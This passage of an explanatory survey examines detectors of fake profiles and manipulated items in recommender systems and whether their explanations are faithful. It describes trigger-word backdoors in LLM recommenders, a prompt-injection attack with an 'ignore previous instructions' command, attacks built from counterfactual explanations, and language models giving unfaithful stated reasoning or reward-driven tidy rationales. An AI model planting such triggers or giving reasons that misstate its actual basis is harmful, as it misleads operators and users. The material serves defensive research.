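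Some features test for a particular type of attack. To look for an average attack, Williams's detector treats each of the profile's top-rated items in turn as the possible target, computes the mean squared distance of the other ratings from their items' averages, and keeps the lowest result. This filler variance is 0.07 for Eve's account and 1.34 for Carla with her poetry book, so Carla's profile doesn't look like an average attack. The calculation also identifies the suspected target, which is more useful to a moderator than a score. For segment attacks, the detector compares the mean rating of the top-rated items with the mean of the rest. A fake fan of children's fantasy who gives only 5s and 1s has the largest possible difference, 4.

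Williams measured how much each feature, on its own, reduced the uncertainty about whether a profile was fake. There were 943 genuine MovieLens users and 5% as many fake profiles, so a feature that separated the two groups perfectly would have reduced the uncertainty by about 0.276 bits.

| Feature | Random | Average | Bandwagon | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the usual profile length | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.269 |
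| RDMA | 0.240 | 0.229 | 0.240 | 0.239 |
| Similarity to neighbours ($k = 450$) | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Filler variance | 0.099 | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.222 |
| Top-rated items minus the rest | 0.130 | 0.189 | 0.131 | 0.276 |

The last feature identified segment attacks perfectly. Profile length was nearly perfect for every attack, but these figures are averages over fake profiles that rated between 3% and 100% of the films. A profile with hundreds of ratings is easy to spot. Filler variance did poorly even on the average attack, for which Williams designed it. Williams still needed the recipe-specific features because the general ones couldn't distinguish fakes from eccentric genuine users, especially when the fakes rated few items.

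*Shilling Attacks Detection in Recommender Systems Based on Target Item Analysis* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2015) still uses RDMA and similarity to neighbours, and also analyses what fake profiles have in common as a group.

### An attribution over profile features

Suppose a simple detector starts at -4.6, the log-odds of a 1% chance that a profile is fake. For each feature, it adds a weight times the profile's difference from the average user on that feature. Because the detector only adds these amounts, they are the features' Shapley values, provided the baseline for each feature is its average.

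| Feature | Eve's account | Carla with the poetry book |
|---|---|---|
| RDMA | +1.5 | +5.5 |
| Filler variance | +2.3 | -0.2 |
| Similarity to neighbours | +2.0 | -0.2 |
| Total | +5.8 | +5.1 |
| Estimated chance of being fake | 77% | 62% |

The detector flags both accounts if its threshold is 50%. A moderator who saw only the percentages would probably close both, but the attributions show that Carla's flag depends entirely on RDMA, and her ratings show that a single poetry book is responsible. Eve's account looks suspicious in three ways. *Unmasking Fake Social Network Accounts* applies SHAP to a similar detector for social networks and compares the results with standard feature-selection methods.

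This is close to the best case for explaining a verdict, but the moderator still learns nothing that the detector didn't have. The detector had all three numbers for Carla and gave RDMA too much weight. With better weights, it would have cleared her without anyone reading an explanation.

Moderators would also spend much of their time on genuine users like Carla, because fakes are so rare. Williams's detector had a false-alarm rate below 3% when fakes made up 1% of users. Even if that rate were 2%, at least two-thirds of the explanations would be about genuine users.

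### From pairs of reviewers to suspicious groups

A profile that looks ordinary on its own may look suspicious next to four others that reviewed the same products in the same week. *Interpretable Review Spammer Group Detection Model Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025), by researchers at Yanshan University, introduces KDCFG, which detects groups of accounts that post fake reviews together and produces counterfactual explanations for its verdicts. The researchers tested it on labelled reviewers from Amazon and Yelp without running a recommender, so their results don't show whether the groups changed anyone's recommendations.

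KDCFG first gives each pair of users who reviewed the same product a suspicion score, which rises as the gaps between their review times and between their ratings shrink. It links the pair if the score is above the average for that product. Because the comparison is relative, nearly every product with several reviewers will produce links, even if nobody attacked it. If three honest readers review a book on days 1, 3 and 30, KDCFG links the first two. When time is counted in days, it links them even if one gave the book a 5 and the other a 1, because the gaps in time are much larger than the gap in ratings.

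A hash function also gives each user a short binary code based on the products they reviewed, with about 12 bits for 5,055 users. The choice of function is important because an ordinary hash function gives unrelated codes to two product lists that differ by a single product. KDCFG then treats every user as a group of one and forms the candidate groups by repeatedly merging the groups whose linked members have the most similar codes.

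A classifier decides which candidates are spammer groups. It uses knowledge distillation, which normally means training a small "student" model to reproduce the output of a larger "teacher". The teacher here is a graph network that hides some of a group's links and features and learns from what remains. The student is much simpler:

$$q_C = \log\,\text{softmax}\Bigl(W_c\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{v \in C}\tanh(W_e x_v + b_e) + b_c\Bigr)$$

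Here $x_v$ is the code of member $v$, $m$ is the number of members, and the $W$ and $b$ terms are learned. The student transforms each member's code, averages the results and outputs the log-probabilities of "spammer group" and "normal group". The researchers describe a loss that moves the student's output toward the teacher's, but their printed formula compares predictions with the true labels and leaves out the teacher's output.

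### A counterfactual that removes links

To explain a verdict, a second network called the generator deletes links between similar members of the group and adds some random links. A third network, the discriminator, classifies the altered group. If the verdict changes from "spammer" to "normal", KDCFG reports the members whose links the generator deleted as the explanation.

In one Amazon example, KDCFG deleted the links among five of a group's nine members, kept those among the other four, and the detector's verdict changed. A moderator could start with those five accounts and check whether they reviewed the same products within a few days of each other. However, five accounts are more than half the group, and KDCFG doesn't search for the smallest change that would alter the verdict.

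The method as published has a more basic problem. The student's formula contains the members' codes but not their links, so deleting links can't change its classification. The change comes from the discriminator, and training rewards both the discriminator and the generator when the discriminator classifies altered groups as normal. A changed classification may therefore show only the effect of this training, not that the original detector relied on those links.

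The researchers' measure of explanation quality avoids part of this problem because it removes members instead of links. They call it fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[p(C_i) - p(\hat C_i)\bigr]$$

Here $p(C_i)$ is the probability of the predicted class for group $i$, and $\hat C_i$ is the group without the members named in the explanation. Removing members changes the student's average. If the estimated chance that a group is fake falls from 0.95 to 0.07, that group contributes 0.88.

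### Detection and explanation scores for KDCFG

The researchers compared KDCFG with five other detectors of fake-review groups (GSCPM, LP-RSG, CSGD-NE, GSDB and HIN-RNN), using the 1,000 most suspicious reviewers that each method found. Precision is the share of those 1,000 who were labelled spammers, and recall is the share of all labelled spammers who were among the 1,000. The table gives KDCFG's reported improvement over the best rival.

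| Dataset | Users | Labelled spammers | Gain in precision | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5,055 | 38% | 13.37% | 17.34% |
| YelpChi | 38,063 | 20% | 72.63% | 43.81% |
| YelpNYC | 160,225 | 18% | 37.46% | 41.22% |
| YelpZip | about 260,000 | 24% | 18.83% | 21.05% |

The reported gains in precision and recall are hard to reconcile. Both measures are calculated from the same number of correctly identified spammers, so KDCFG's relative gain over a given rival should be identical for both if the 1,000-reviewer cut-off and the test data are the same. The researchers may have compared KDCFG with a different rival for each measure, or the test sets may have differed.

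Two of the five methods compared with KDCFG, HIN-RNN and CSGD-NE, did worse than chance on YelpChi. Their precision was about 0 and 0.10, and picking reviewers at random would give about 0.20. KDCFG learns from labelled groups, whereas four of the five other methods rank groups by indicators chosen in advance. KDCFG's settings were also tuned for each dataset, but the other methods kept the settings from their original papers.

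On a measure that combines precision and recall, the full version of KDCFG scored 11.5% higher on the Amazon data than a version without the suspicion links and the new clustering method. It scored 8.3% higher than a version that used an ordinary autoencoder instead of distillation, and 24.4% higher than one whose teacher hid links and features at random. On this dataset, a teacher with random masking was therefore worse than no teacher.

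KDCFG's explanations had higher fidelity than those of PGM-Explainer, SubgraphX, GNNExplainer, CAL and Causal-GNN. Its fidelity was about 0.88 on Amazon, 0.63 on YelpChi, 0.59 on YelpNYC and 0.56 on YelpZip, which was 6% to 7% higher than the best of the other methods on each dataset. The best of those methods must therefore have already scored above 0.8 on Amazon.

High fidelity partly results from accurate detection. KDCFG's training labels depend on the proportion of spammers in a group, so removing the spammers should change how any good classifier labels the group. Removing the same number of members at random would have shown how much of the drop came from choosing the right ones. Fidelity also doesn't measure whether seeing the five accounts would help a moderator make better decisions, and the researchers didn't ask any moderators.

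### Whether people find the explanations useful

In *Do the Explanations Make Sense?*, Shajalal, Atabuzzaman and colleagues (2025) asked people about their explanations, although their detectors classify the text of a single review rather than a profile. They trained two language models, DistilBERT and XLNet, to recognise fake reviews. Both were about 96% accurate on 40,000 reviews, half of them written by older language models. The explanations highlight important words using layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output and divides it among the inputs, one layer at a time.

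Twelve master's students in business informatics rated three reviews from 1 star (fake) to 5 stars (genuine), then rated them again after seeing the highlighted words. The students didn't know that all three reviews were fake.

| | Mean before | Mean after | Moved toward "fake" | Moved toward "genuine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | 1.67 | 1.42 | 2 | 0 |
| Review 2 | 1.83 | 2.25 | 1 | 6 |
| Review 3 | 3.58 | 3.33 | 2 | 1 |

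The students left 24 of their 36 ratings unchanged. Of the 12 they changed, five became more accurate and seven less accurate. The average over all three reviews barely fell, from 2.36 to 2.33. Half the students found Review 2 more believable after seeing an explanation of why it was fake, a result Shajalal and colleagues don't discuss.

In interviews, several students said they judged a review by its structure, tone and length, which highlighting single words didn't capture. One rated the explanations' usefulness "Two out of 10", and another gave them two or three. The student whose rating changed most, lowering Review 3 from 5 stars to 2, said seeing "excellent", "amazing" and "great" highlighted had made the praise look fake. Another student thought adjectives were a sign of a real review, so the same highlights could have persuaded him that the review was real.

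Twelve students and three reviews are too few to estimate the size of any effect. The experiment had no comparison group that rated the reviews twice without explanations. It also included no genuine reviews, so it couldn't show whether the explanations made people suspicious of those too.

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) avoids these problems with a larger experiment. It used 800 genuine TripAdvisor hotel reviews and 800 fakes by paid writers. The detector, a linear model based on word counts, was 87% accurate on the 320 reviews held back for testing. Lai and Tan recruited 80 crowd workers for each form of assistance, and each worker judged 20 reviews.

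Highlighting the ten most important words without showing the detector's prediction improved people's accuracy only slightly. Showing the prediction improved it by about 21% relative to no assistance, and adding a statement that the detector was 87% accurate raised the improvement to about 46%. When people could see the prediction, adding an explanation helped about as much as adding the statement of accuracy, possibly because an explanation makes people more willing to follow the detector, whether or not they understand how it reached its prediction.

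People trusted correct verdicts more often than incorrect ones, so they weren't following the detector blindly. But in another test, telling people the detector's accuracy made them more likely to trust it, even when the stated accuracy was poor. If unaided people are right about half the time, as earlier research on these reviews found, improvements of 21% and 46% bring them to roughly 61% and 73%, both below the accuracy of the detector alone.

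People may need to learn what the highlights mean before they can use them. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) presents tutorials that teach people a model's patterns before they judge the same hotel reviews. The title suggests why this might help, since a highlighted city name is hard to interpret without training.

### What can improve when the score stays the same

An explanation computed after a detector has scored a profile or group doesn't change the score, so the detection and false-alarm rates at any given threshold stay the same. Such explanations can improve results only if they help analysts make better decisions about flags, help engineers correct the detector, or help genuine users appeal.

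Researchers have measured the first of these only indirectly. In both experiments, students or crowd workers judged the text of reviews. A shop's analysts might do better because they can check evidence that the detector lacks, such as payment records or whether the reviewer bought the product. A direct test would give two groups of analysts the same flagged profiles, with a realistic ratio of fake to genuine, and show explanations to only one group. It would then compare how many fakes each group caught and how many genuine users each cleared.

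Corrections to a detector are easier to test, because engineers can measure its accuracy before and after. In Carla's case, they could limit how much one rating of an obscure book adds to RDMA, then check how many genuine users like Carla are no longer flagged and how many attackers like Eve are missed. The KDCFG researchers claim that training on counterfactual groups makes their model more tolerant of noise, which would be such a correction. But they didn't compare detection with and without those groups, so the claim is untested.

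None of these studies measured appeals. An explanation could show Carla which rating caused the flag, and she could respond with a receipt for the poetry book. A trial would need to count how many wrongly closed accounts a site restored with and without explanations. Eve can appeal too, so the trial would also need to count how many fake accounts the site restored by mistake.

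## Language models that judge profiles and item descriptions

The statistics behind Carla's flag depend only on ratings, so they would have been the same if her poetry collection had been a car manual. A language model can read titles and descriptions, so it can check whether the items in a profile make sense together and write a reason for its verdict. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses one this way to find fake users. Two other detectors, Poison Scanner and GuardAgent, look for manipulated text in the items themselves.

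SemanticShield and GuardAgent give written reasons, while Poison Scanner gives only a label. All three were evaluated on whether their verdicts were correct, but the evaluations did not cover whether the written reasons were faithful to how the model reached its verdict.

### A cheap screen, then an audit

SemanticShield starts with a screen that uses only the record of who interacted with what, which is much cheaper than running a language model on every user. The screen marks a user as suspicious in either of two cases:

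- The user's history is very similar to someone else's, after PCA has compressed both to a few numbers. The screen would probably catch Eve's near-identical accounts here.
- Unpopular items make up a large share of the history.

SemanticShield treats any account it doesn't send to the language model as genuine. If Eve gave each of her fake accounts a different set of best-sellers as filler, the language model might never check them, even if the books in each profile fitted together badly.

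For each suspicious user, a prompt instructs the language model to act as an auditor, explain its reasoning and give a verdict. The prompt also describes how genuine users of the site behave and lists the titles and descriptions of the suspicious user's items. Li and colleagues first used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, to score each user from 1 to 5, and treated users who scored below 3 as fake. They then fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to answer "Real" or "Fake", and used it as the final SemanticShield auditor.

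Suppose one of Eve's accounts and a genuine reader called Dana have each rated six books, with identical statistics.

| Rating minus the book's average | Ratings the book has | Eve's account | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.6 | 25 | Eve's fantasy novel | A first novel about dragons |
| +0.2 | 800 | A submarine thriller | Book 1 of a wizard series |
| -0.1 | 600 | A tax guide for landlords | Book 2 of the series |
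| +0.3 | 500 | A dinosaur picture book | Book 3 of the series |
| -0.2 | 300 | A diesel engine manual | A history of witchcraft |
| +0.1 | 250 | A low-salt cookbook | A guide to drawing fantasy maps |

RDMA and filler variance are the same for both accounts, but anyone who reads the titles can see that Dana's books belong together and that Eve's look random. A statistic based on which books people tend to rate together could detect some of this difference, but only for books with enough raters in common, whereas titles are available even for new books.

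The auditor also lacks some information that the statistics use. Its prompt lists the items a user interacted with but leaves out the ratings, so it can't distinguish a fan of the wizard series from someone who gave every volume 1 star. It also processes one user at a time, so only the screen can detect when several accounts have nearly the same history.

### What the fine-tuning rewards

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the auditor with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers about the same user, and each answer receives a total reward. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The total has four parts:

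- The format reward is for following the response template.
- The clarity reward is for setting out the reasoning in numbered steps, which a simple text search detects.
- The consistency reward penalises reasoning that contradicts the verdict.
- The task reward depends on whether the verdict is correct.

If $y$ is the verdict and $y^*$ the true label, the task reward is

$$r_{\text{task}} = \begin{cases} +R_1 & \text{if } y = y^* \\ -R_1 & \text{if } y \neq y^* \text{ and } y^* = \text{Real} \\ -R_2 & \text{if } y \neq y^* \text{ and } y^* = \text{Fake} \end{cases} \qquad R_2 > R_1 > 0$$

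The auditor therefore loses more reward by missing a fake user than by accusing a genuine one. If the auditor thinks a user is fake with probability $p$, answering "Fake" earns more on average when $p > 2R_1/(3R_1+R_2)$. With $R_1 = 1$ and $R_2 = 2$, this threshold is 40%.

Suppose we keep the same values, add 1 each for format and clarity, and subtract 1 for a contradiction. Four answers about Eve's account would then score as follows.

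| Answer | Format | Clarity | Consistency | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake, because the books don't fit together | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Fake, because the account has no cookbooks | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Fake, after reasoning that concludes "Real" | 1 | 1 | -1 | 1 | 2 |
| Real, because the reader has wide interests | 1 | 1 | 0 | -2 | 0 |

The average is 2, so training encourages the first two answers equally, even though the account does have a cookbook. With these rewards, the auditor learns to give tidy reasons that agree with its verdicts, but the rewards don't depend on whether a reason is true or whether it influenced the verdict.

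### Detection and false-alarm rates

Li and colleagues used MovieLens 1M, the news dataset MIND with 50,000 readers, and the 10,560 most active users in a set of Amazon clothing reviews. They attacked LightGCN, chose five target items at random, and added one fake user for every 100 genuine ones. Two of the six attacks were the familiar random and bandwagon patterns. The other four (GTA, PoisonRec, PipAttack and CLeaR) use deep learning to build the fake profiles. The table gives each method's detection rate followed by its false-alarm rate, both averaged over the six attacks. The first four methods are conventional behavioural detectors.

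| Method | MovieLens | MIND | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect | 21.4% / 16.8% | 34.2% / 44.2% | 26.4% / 31.7% |
| CBS | 95.0% / 1.6% | 86.4% / 1.7% | 76.9% / 1.8% |
| GAGE | 40.3% / 24.9% | 83.3% / 5.3% | 88.9% / 6.5% |
| DGA-MFCA | 58.9% / 10.1% | 81.4% / 17.1% | 65.0% / 7.7% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 92.7% / 0.7% | 86.1% / 1.0% | 91.6% / 2.3% |
| SemanticShield | 100% / 0.07% | 99.4% / 0.24% | 99.7% / 0.51% |

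SemanticShield also detected 96.7% to 100% of the fake users in two attacks absent from its training data, GOAT and FedRecAttack, with false-alarm rates of at most 0.51%. *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* (2021) had found GOAT among the hardest attacks for three older detectors to detect.

These results are excellent, but the samples seem small. All of SemanticShield's detection rates are multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests about 60 fake users in each test, although 1% of MIND's readers would be 500. With 60 fake users, a rate of 98.3% means one was missed, and even detecting all 60 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 95%.

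Most of SemanticShield's advantage seems to come from fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the much larger Llama model detected slightly fewer fakes than CBS on two of the three datasets, though with fewer false alarms. The fine-tuning data contained labelled examples of all six attacks in the table, so only the results for GOAT and FedRecAttack show how well the auditor handles unfamiliar attacks.

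Li and colleagues didn't test the system without the screen or without the auditor, so the effect of removing either is unknown. When they varied the screen's two thresholds on MovieLens, it caught nearly all the fakes over a wide range of settings but also flagged a small share of genuine users. The auditor can't recover fakes that the screen missed, so it contributes by clearing the genuine users the screen flagged. The fine-tuned model was over 95% accurate on the users the screen passed to it.

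### Genuine users whose items don't fit together

Eve's six books could also belong to a family that shares an account. One parent might let out a flat, the other might repair boats and have high blood pressure, and their child might like dinosaurs. The auditor might well label this account fake, because it cannot detect that three people use it.

*Scientific Paper Recommendation Systems* (2022) defines "gray sheep" as users who don't consistently agree or disagree with any group. SemanticShield's screen gives them some protection, because a user who resembles nobody passes the similarity test and reaches the auditor only if their history is also full of obscure items. Carla would be at greater risk if she bought mostly little-known poetry.

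Gray sheep could be wrongly flagged much more often than the average user. On the clothing data, a false-alarm rate of 0.51% amounts to about 54 of 10,560 users. If 5% of the users were gray sheep and all the false alarms fell on them, about one gray sheep in ten would be wrongly flagged. Li and colleagues don't break down false alarms by type of user. They also kept only the most active clothing shoppers, so their results provide little evidence about people with short histories.

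At an injection rate of about 1%, roughly two-thirds of SemanticShield's flags on the clothing data would be correct. If only one user in a thousand were fake, the share would fall to about 16%.

### Poison Scanner and trigger words in titles

Some newer recommenders are language models that read a list of titles and choose one. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) shows how fake users can plant a backdoor in such a system. The attacker adds a trigger, such as the word "Ethereal", to a few titles and creates fake users who choose those items. After training on this data, the recommender tends to choose any item with the trigger in its title, regardless of the user's tastes. The attack on a recommender called LLaRA succeeded at least 95% of the time when poisoned examples made up 1% of the training data.

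Poison Scanner is a language model that checks each title and outputs "Yes" if it contains a trigger and "No" otherwise. The site removes flagged items from the list before passing it to the recommender. To train the scanner, Ning and colleagues inserted random words and characters into Netflix titles as triggers. A second language model rewrote these triggers to make them more fluent, and learned to produce more of the kind that the scanner misclassified.

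The defence was tested on film, music and game data and compared with several others. One of these, Chain-of-Scrutiny (CoS), prompts a language model to write out reasoning for a recommendation and then judge whether that reasoning is sensible. The table shows how often the attack on LLaRA still succeeded across the three datasets and two trigger positions.

| Trigger | No defence | CoS | Poison Scanner |
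|---|---|---|---|
| Character code (U+0D2E) | 96–100% | 98–100% | 0–0.1% |
| Word ("Ethereal") | 98–100% | 98–100% | 15–52% |
| Sentence ("Dreams dance in moonlight's embrace") | 98–100% | 98–100% | 0–9% |

CoS is the only one of these methods designed to detect an attack by explaining the recommendation, and it made almost no difference. Ning and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose model lacks sufficient knowledge of recommendation. A language model can also give a plausible reason to recommend almost any well-known film, which is another likely cause. If the recommender chooses *Braveheart* because of a trigger, the explanation "this viewer likes historical dramas" may still sound convincing.

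Poison Scanner did worst on single words, probably because a word like "Ethereal" could easily belong in a real title. Training was also essential to control false alarms. In the worst case, an untrained scanner removed so many genuine items that the share of correct recommendations fell from 47% to 7%, whereas with the trained scanner it fell only to 44%.

Poison Scanner outputs only a label, with no written reason to test. An operator could get a simple counterfactual explanation by deleting one word of the title at a time and rerunning the scanner. If deleting "Ethereal" changed the answer from "Yes" to "No", the operator could search for other titles containing that word and then for the accounts that chose them.

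### GuardAgent and its memory of earlier cases

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2027), in *GuardAgent*, address a related attack that needs no fake users and no change to the training data. A seller rewrites the title or description of a product so that a language-model recommender ranks it higher. This isn't data poisoning, but the detector is relevant here because it gives reasons and updates its rules when it makes mistakes. It learns as follows:

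1. A language model receives a genuine text and a manipulated one, applies a list of written rules, and explains which text it thinks is manipulated.
2. If it chooses wrongly, GuardAgent saves the pair along with the mistaken explanation.
3. After three mistakes, GPT-5 compares the texts and revises the rules.
4. To judge a new text, GPT-5 receives the latest rules and the three most similar examples from memory. It answers "Yes" or "No" and gives an explanation.

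The main test covered six kinds of manipulation, including typos, synonyms and complete rewrites by a language model. On Amazon listings for musical instruments, GuardAgent detected 88% of the manipulated texts and flagged 3% of the genuine ones. On Yelp, it detected 68% and flagged 1%. A version with similar examples but no rules detected 79% on Amazon and 65% on Yelp, and one with fixed rules detected 75% and 48%. The examples and the revised rules therefore both helped.

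Half the test texts were manipulated. If only 1% of a shop's listings were manipulated and GuardAgent had the same error rates as on the Amazon data, about 23% of its flags would be correct. It could easily wrongly flag a small seller who makes typing errors or likes exclamation marks. Yang and colleagues recommend human review for decisions with serious consequences.

GuardAgent also detected every example of DrunkAgent, an attack that was absent from its training data. The attack looks easy to detect, since the example printed in the paper contains rows of exclamation marks and a command to ignore previous instructions. GuardAgent's explanation for that example lists odd punctuation, promotional wording, vague claims and suspicious quotation marks, but omits the command, which is the most obvious sign of an attack.

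Yang and colleagues call these explanations faithful, but they support this with individual examples and list better faithfulness as future work. The output format is another reason for doubt. The model generates the decision first, so the printed explanation can't have influenced it. GPT-5 may have reasoned before answering, but the printed explanation might not match that reasoning.

### Why a correct verdict doesn't confirm the reason

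In the SemanticShield experiment, every fake user on a given dataset had the same number of interactions, based on the average for genuine users. On MovieLens, that would be about 166 films. Genuine histories vary widely in length, so a model could learn during fine-tuning to flag histories of about that length. It could then write "these films don't fit together" every time and still receive the full reward. Its verdicts would be correct, and its stated reasons might be true of the profiles, but the verdicts would be based on history length. There is no evidence that SemanticShield does this, but its detection rates don't rule it out.

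Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out what a faithful written reason requires in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. The answer should depend on the stated reasoning, changing an important step should change the answer, and the reasoning should include every important cause. They add that the reasoning should be logically sound, although a model that reasons badly could still report its reasoning accurately.

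Language models often fail these conditions. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using memorised patterns, but when asked how, it described the method taught in school. These are older models, and such tests can overstate the problem, so the percentages may not apply to a current auditor. Still, about 22% of the 1,000 papers that Barez and colleagues examined relied on a model's written reasoning as an account of how it reached its answer.

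An unfaithful reason can still help a moderator. If the stated reason is that one account rated a diesel manual, a landlord's tax guide and a fantasy novel, the moderator can check the ratings and investigate further. But an engineer correcting the detector and a genuine user appealing a flag both need to know what caused it. For example, a family sharing one account could explain why its books are so varied and remain blocked because the length of the account's history caused the flag.

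### Testing a reason by editing the profile

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) test explanations by editing the prompt and rerunning the model. In one case, a model misdescribed the output of a short computer program in 26 of 30 runs. They suspected that the input names "max" and "min" had misled it, and when they renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 runs. In another case, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When they changed the phrase to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

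The same approach would work for SemanticShield. Suppose that it flags Eve's account and blames the diesel manual and the tax guide. A researcher could make three edits:

1. Replace those two books with fantasy novels of similar popularity. If the reason is faithful, the auditor should become less likely to answer "Fake".
2. Replace two books that the reason doesn't mention, also with fantasy novels. This should have less effect.
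3. Keep the same mixture of subjects but make the history longer or shorter. If this changes the verdict, the reason has left out an important cause.

The first edit could leave the verdict unchanged even if the reason is partly right, because the remaining books might be odd enough to produce the same verdict on their own. The same problem arose with Alice's two perfect matches, where deleting either one changed nothing. Replacing larger groups of books would help distinguish a partly right reason from a wrong one.

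The result may also depend on how researchers score the faithfulness of the model's reasons. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Tests that make a simple edit and check for a clear outcome, such as whether the verdict changes, would leave less room for such disagreement.

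### The cost of an audit and of a test

Li and colleagues don't report a cost per user, but it can be roughly estimated. A history of 166 films might take 2,500 tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes), and a verdict with reasoning another 300. At the prices Karvonen and colleagues give for Claude Opus, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, one audit would cost about 2 cents. Auditing a million users would cost $20,000, or $1,000 if the screen passed only 5% of them to the auditor. Long product descriptions would raise the cost, but a model as small as SemanticShield's should be much cheaper to run.

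Testing a reason costs far more than producing it. Running each of the three edits 30 times would take 90 more audits, or about $1.80 per user at the same prices, similar to the $1 to $2 that Karvonen and colleagues report for a full investigation. A site could hardly do this for all 50,000 users such a screen would pass on, but testing a random sample of 200 flags would cost about $360 and show how often the auditor's reasons predict what changes its verdicts.

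## Attackers who exploit or evade explanations

If Eve could read SemanticShield's explanation for flagging an account, she would learn which books looked out of place, just as a moderator does. Explanations of recommendations carry a similar risk, and sites deliberately show those to customers. In *The Dark Side of Explanations*, Chen, Silvestri and colleagues (2023) used counterfactual explanations to build fake profiles. They believe their attack, H-CARS, is the first of its kind.

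### How counterfactual explanations help an attacker

An attacker can use an explanation to learn which purchases led to a recommendation. Suppose Alice has bought 30 books and the site recommends a novel about dragons. An attacker who sees only the recommendation can't tell which of the 30 books led to it. If the site explains that the dragon novel wouldn't have been on her list without the two wizard novels in her history, the attacker knows which of the 435 possible pairs matters. The attacker also learns that the site wouldn't recommend the dragon novel to a hypothetical reader who had bought only Alice's other 28 books.

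An attacker with enough of these explanations can train a substitute model that behaves more like the real recommender, design fake profiles that work on the substitute, and add them to the real site. H-CARS builds its substitute from logical rules of the form "a user who chose these items should get this one". These rules suit explanations that identify the items a recommendation depends on.

Because these explanations draw only on Alice's own history, they are more useful for planning a shilling attack than for finding one.

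Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see inside the recommender and has only part of the interaction data. They also assume that the attacker can request a recommendation list for any user and a counterfactual explanation for any user-item pair. This second assumption is strong, because a shop would normally explain Alice's recommendations only to Alice. In the experiment, they generated counterfactuals for 60% of the interactions.

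### What the H-CARS experiment measured

Chen and colleagues compared H-CARS with a bandwagon attack and two attacks that compute their profiles by optimisation, DL-Attack and RAPU-R. Each attack promoted five target items. The experiment used data from 943 MovieLens users and 31,668 Yelp users. The two recommenders were neural collaborative filtering (NCF) and relational collaborative filtering (RCF), which also uses relations between items.

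The table shows the percentage of users who had at least one target in their top ten when the attacker controlled 5% of users. The first figure in each cell is for 80% of the training data and the second for 30%.

| Data and recommender | Bandwagon | DL-Attack | RAPU-R | H-CARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, NCF | 0.26 / 0.10 | 0.82 / 0.23 | 0.86 / 0.29 | 0.91 / 0.35 |
| MovieLens, RCF | 0.14 / 0.08 | 0.71 / 0.22 | 0.73 / 0.21 | 0.76 / 0.26 |
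| Yelp, NCF | 0.21 / 0.08 | 0.73 / 0.11 | 0.74 / 0.12 | 0.76 / 0.16 |
| Yelp, RCF | 0.18 / 0.10 | 0.63 / 0.15 | 0.63 / 0.16 | 0.66 / 0.20 |

These effects are small. The best result, 0.91%, is about nine of the 943 MovieLens users. Ten films picked at random would include at least one of the five targets about 3% of the time. So either the targets were very unlikely to be recommended even before the attack, or the published table's heading is wrong to describe the hit ratios as multiplied by 100. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the targets were recommended without an attack.

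H-CARS had its largest advantage when data was scarce. Averaged over both recommenders and all four numbers of fake users, its hit ratio was about 6% higher than RAPU-R's on MovieLens and 4% higher on Yelp with 80% of the data, and about 25% higher on both with 30%. The comparison can't show that explanations make up for missing data, because Chen and colleagues also gave the counterfactuals to the other attacks, as examples of what not to recommend.

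Chen and colleagues trained the substitute model with and without counterfactuals, and it was more accurate with them. *The Dark Side of Explanations* reports that this gain grew as the training data increased, whereas one would expect it to shrink if explanations mainly replaced missing data. The test measured the substitute's accuracy, not the attack's success. Running the whole attack with and without explanations would have shown how much they helped it. Chen and colleagues call for stronger defences but didn't test H-CARS against any detector.

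### Influence functions as a tool for attack

Influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change without a given rating, can help plan an attack as well as trace one. In *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) used them to choose which genuine users a push attack should focus on. They estimated how much each user's ratings affected the target item's predicted ratings across the site. They then selected the 400 most influential users and computed fake profiles to get the target item into those users' top ten recommendations.

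They tested this on matrix factorisation, using data from 8,844 users of Amazon's digital music store and 11,534 Yelp users. The attack added one fake user for every 100 genuine ones. The table shows the share of genuine users whose top ten recommendations included the target item, before and after a detector removed the accounts it flagged.

| Users the attack concentrated on | Music, before | Music, after | Yelp, before | Yelp, after |
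|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17% | 0.11% | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| 400 random users | 20.5% | 9.3% | 41.7% | 16.1% |
| All users | 24.9% | 12.8% | 43.2% | 17.7% |
| 400 most influential users | 25.7% | 12.2% | 44.2% | 18.3% |

Choosing users by influence worked better than choosing them at random. Compared with optimising for all users, it was less than one percentage point better, and slightly worse on the music data after detection, so most of the attack's strength came from the optimisation.

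The detector classified users by six statistics about their ratings, including RDMA, and used no explanations. Fang and colleagues trained it on 800 fake users from the same attack, which is an unusual advantage, but it still missed many fakes, probably because they rated filler items close to each item's average. Removing the flagged accounts reduced the hit ratio by almost four-fifths when the number of fake users was 0.5% of the number of genuine users, but by only about a third when it was 5%.

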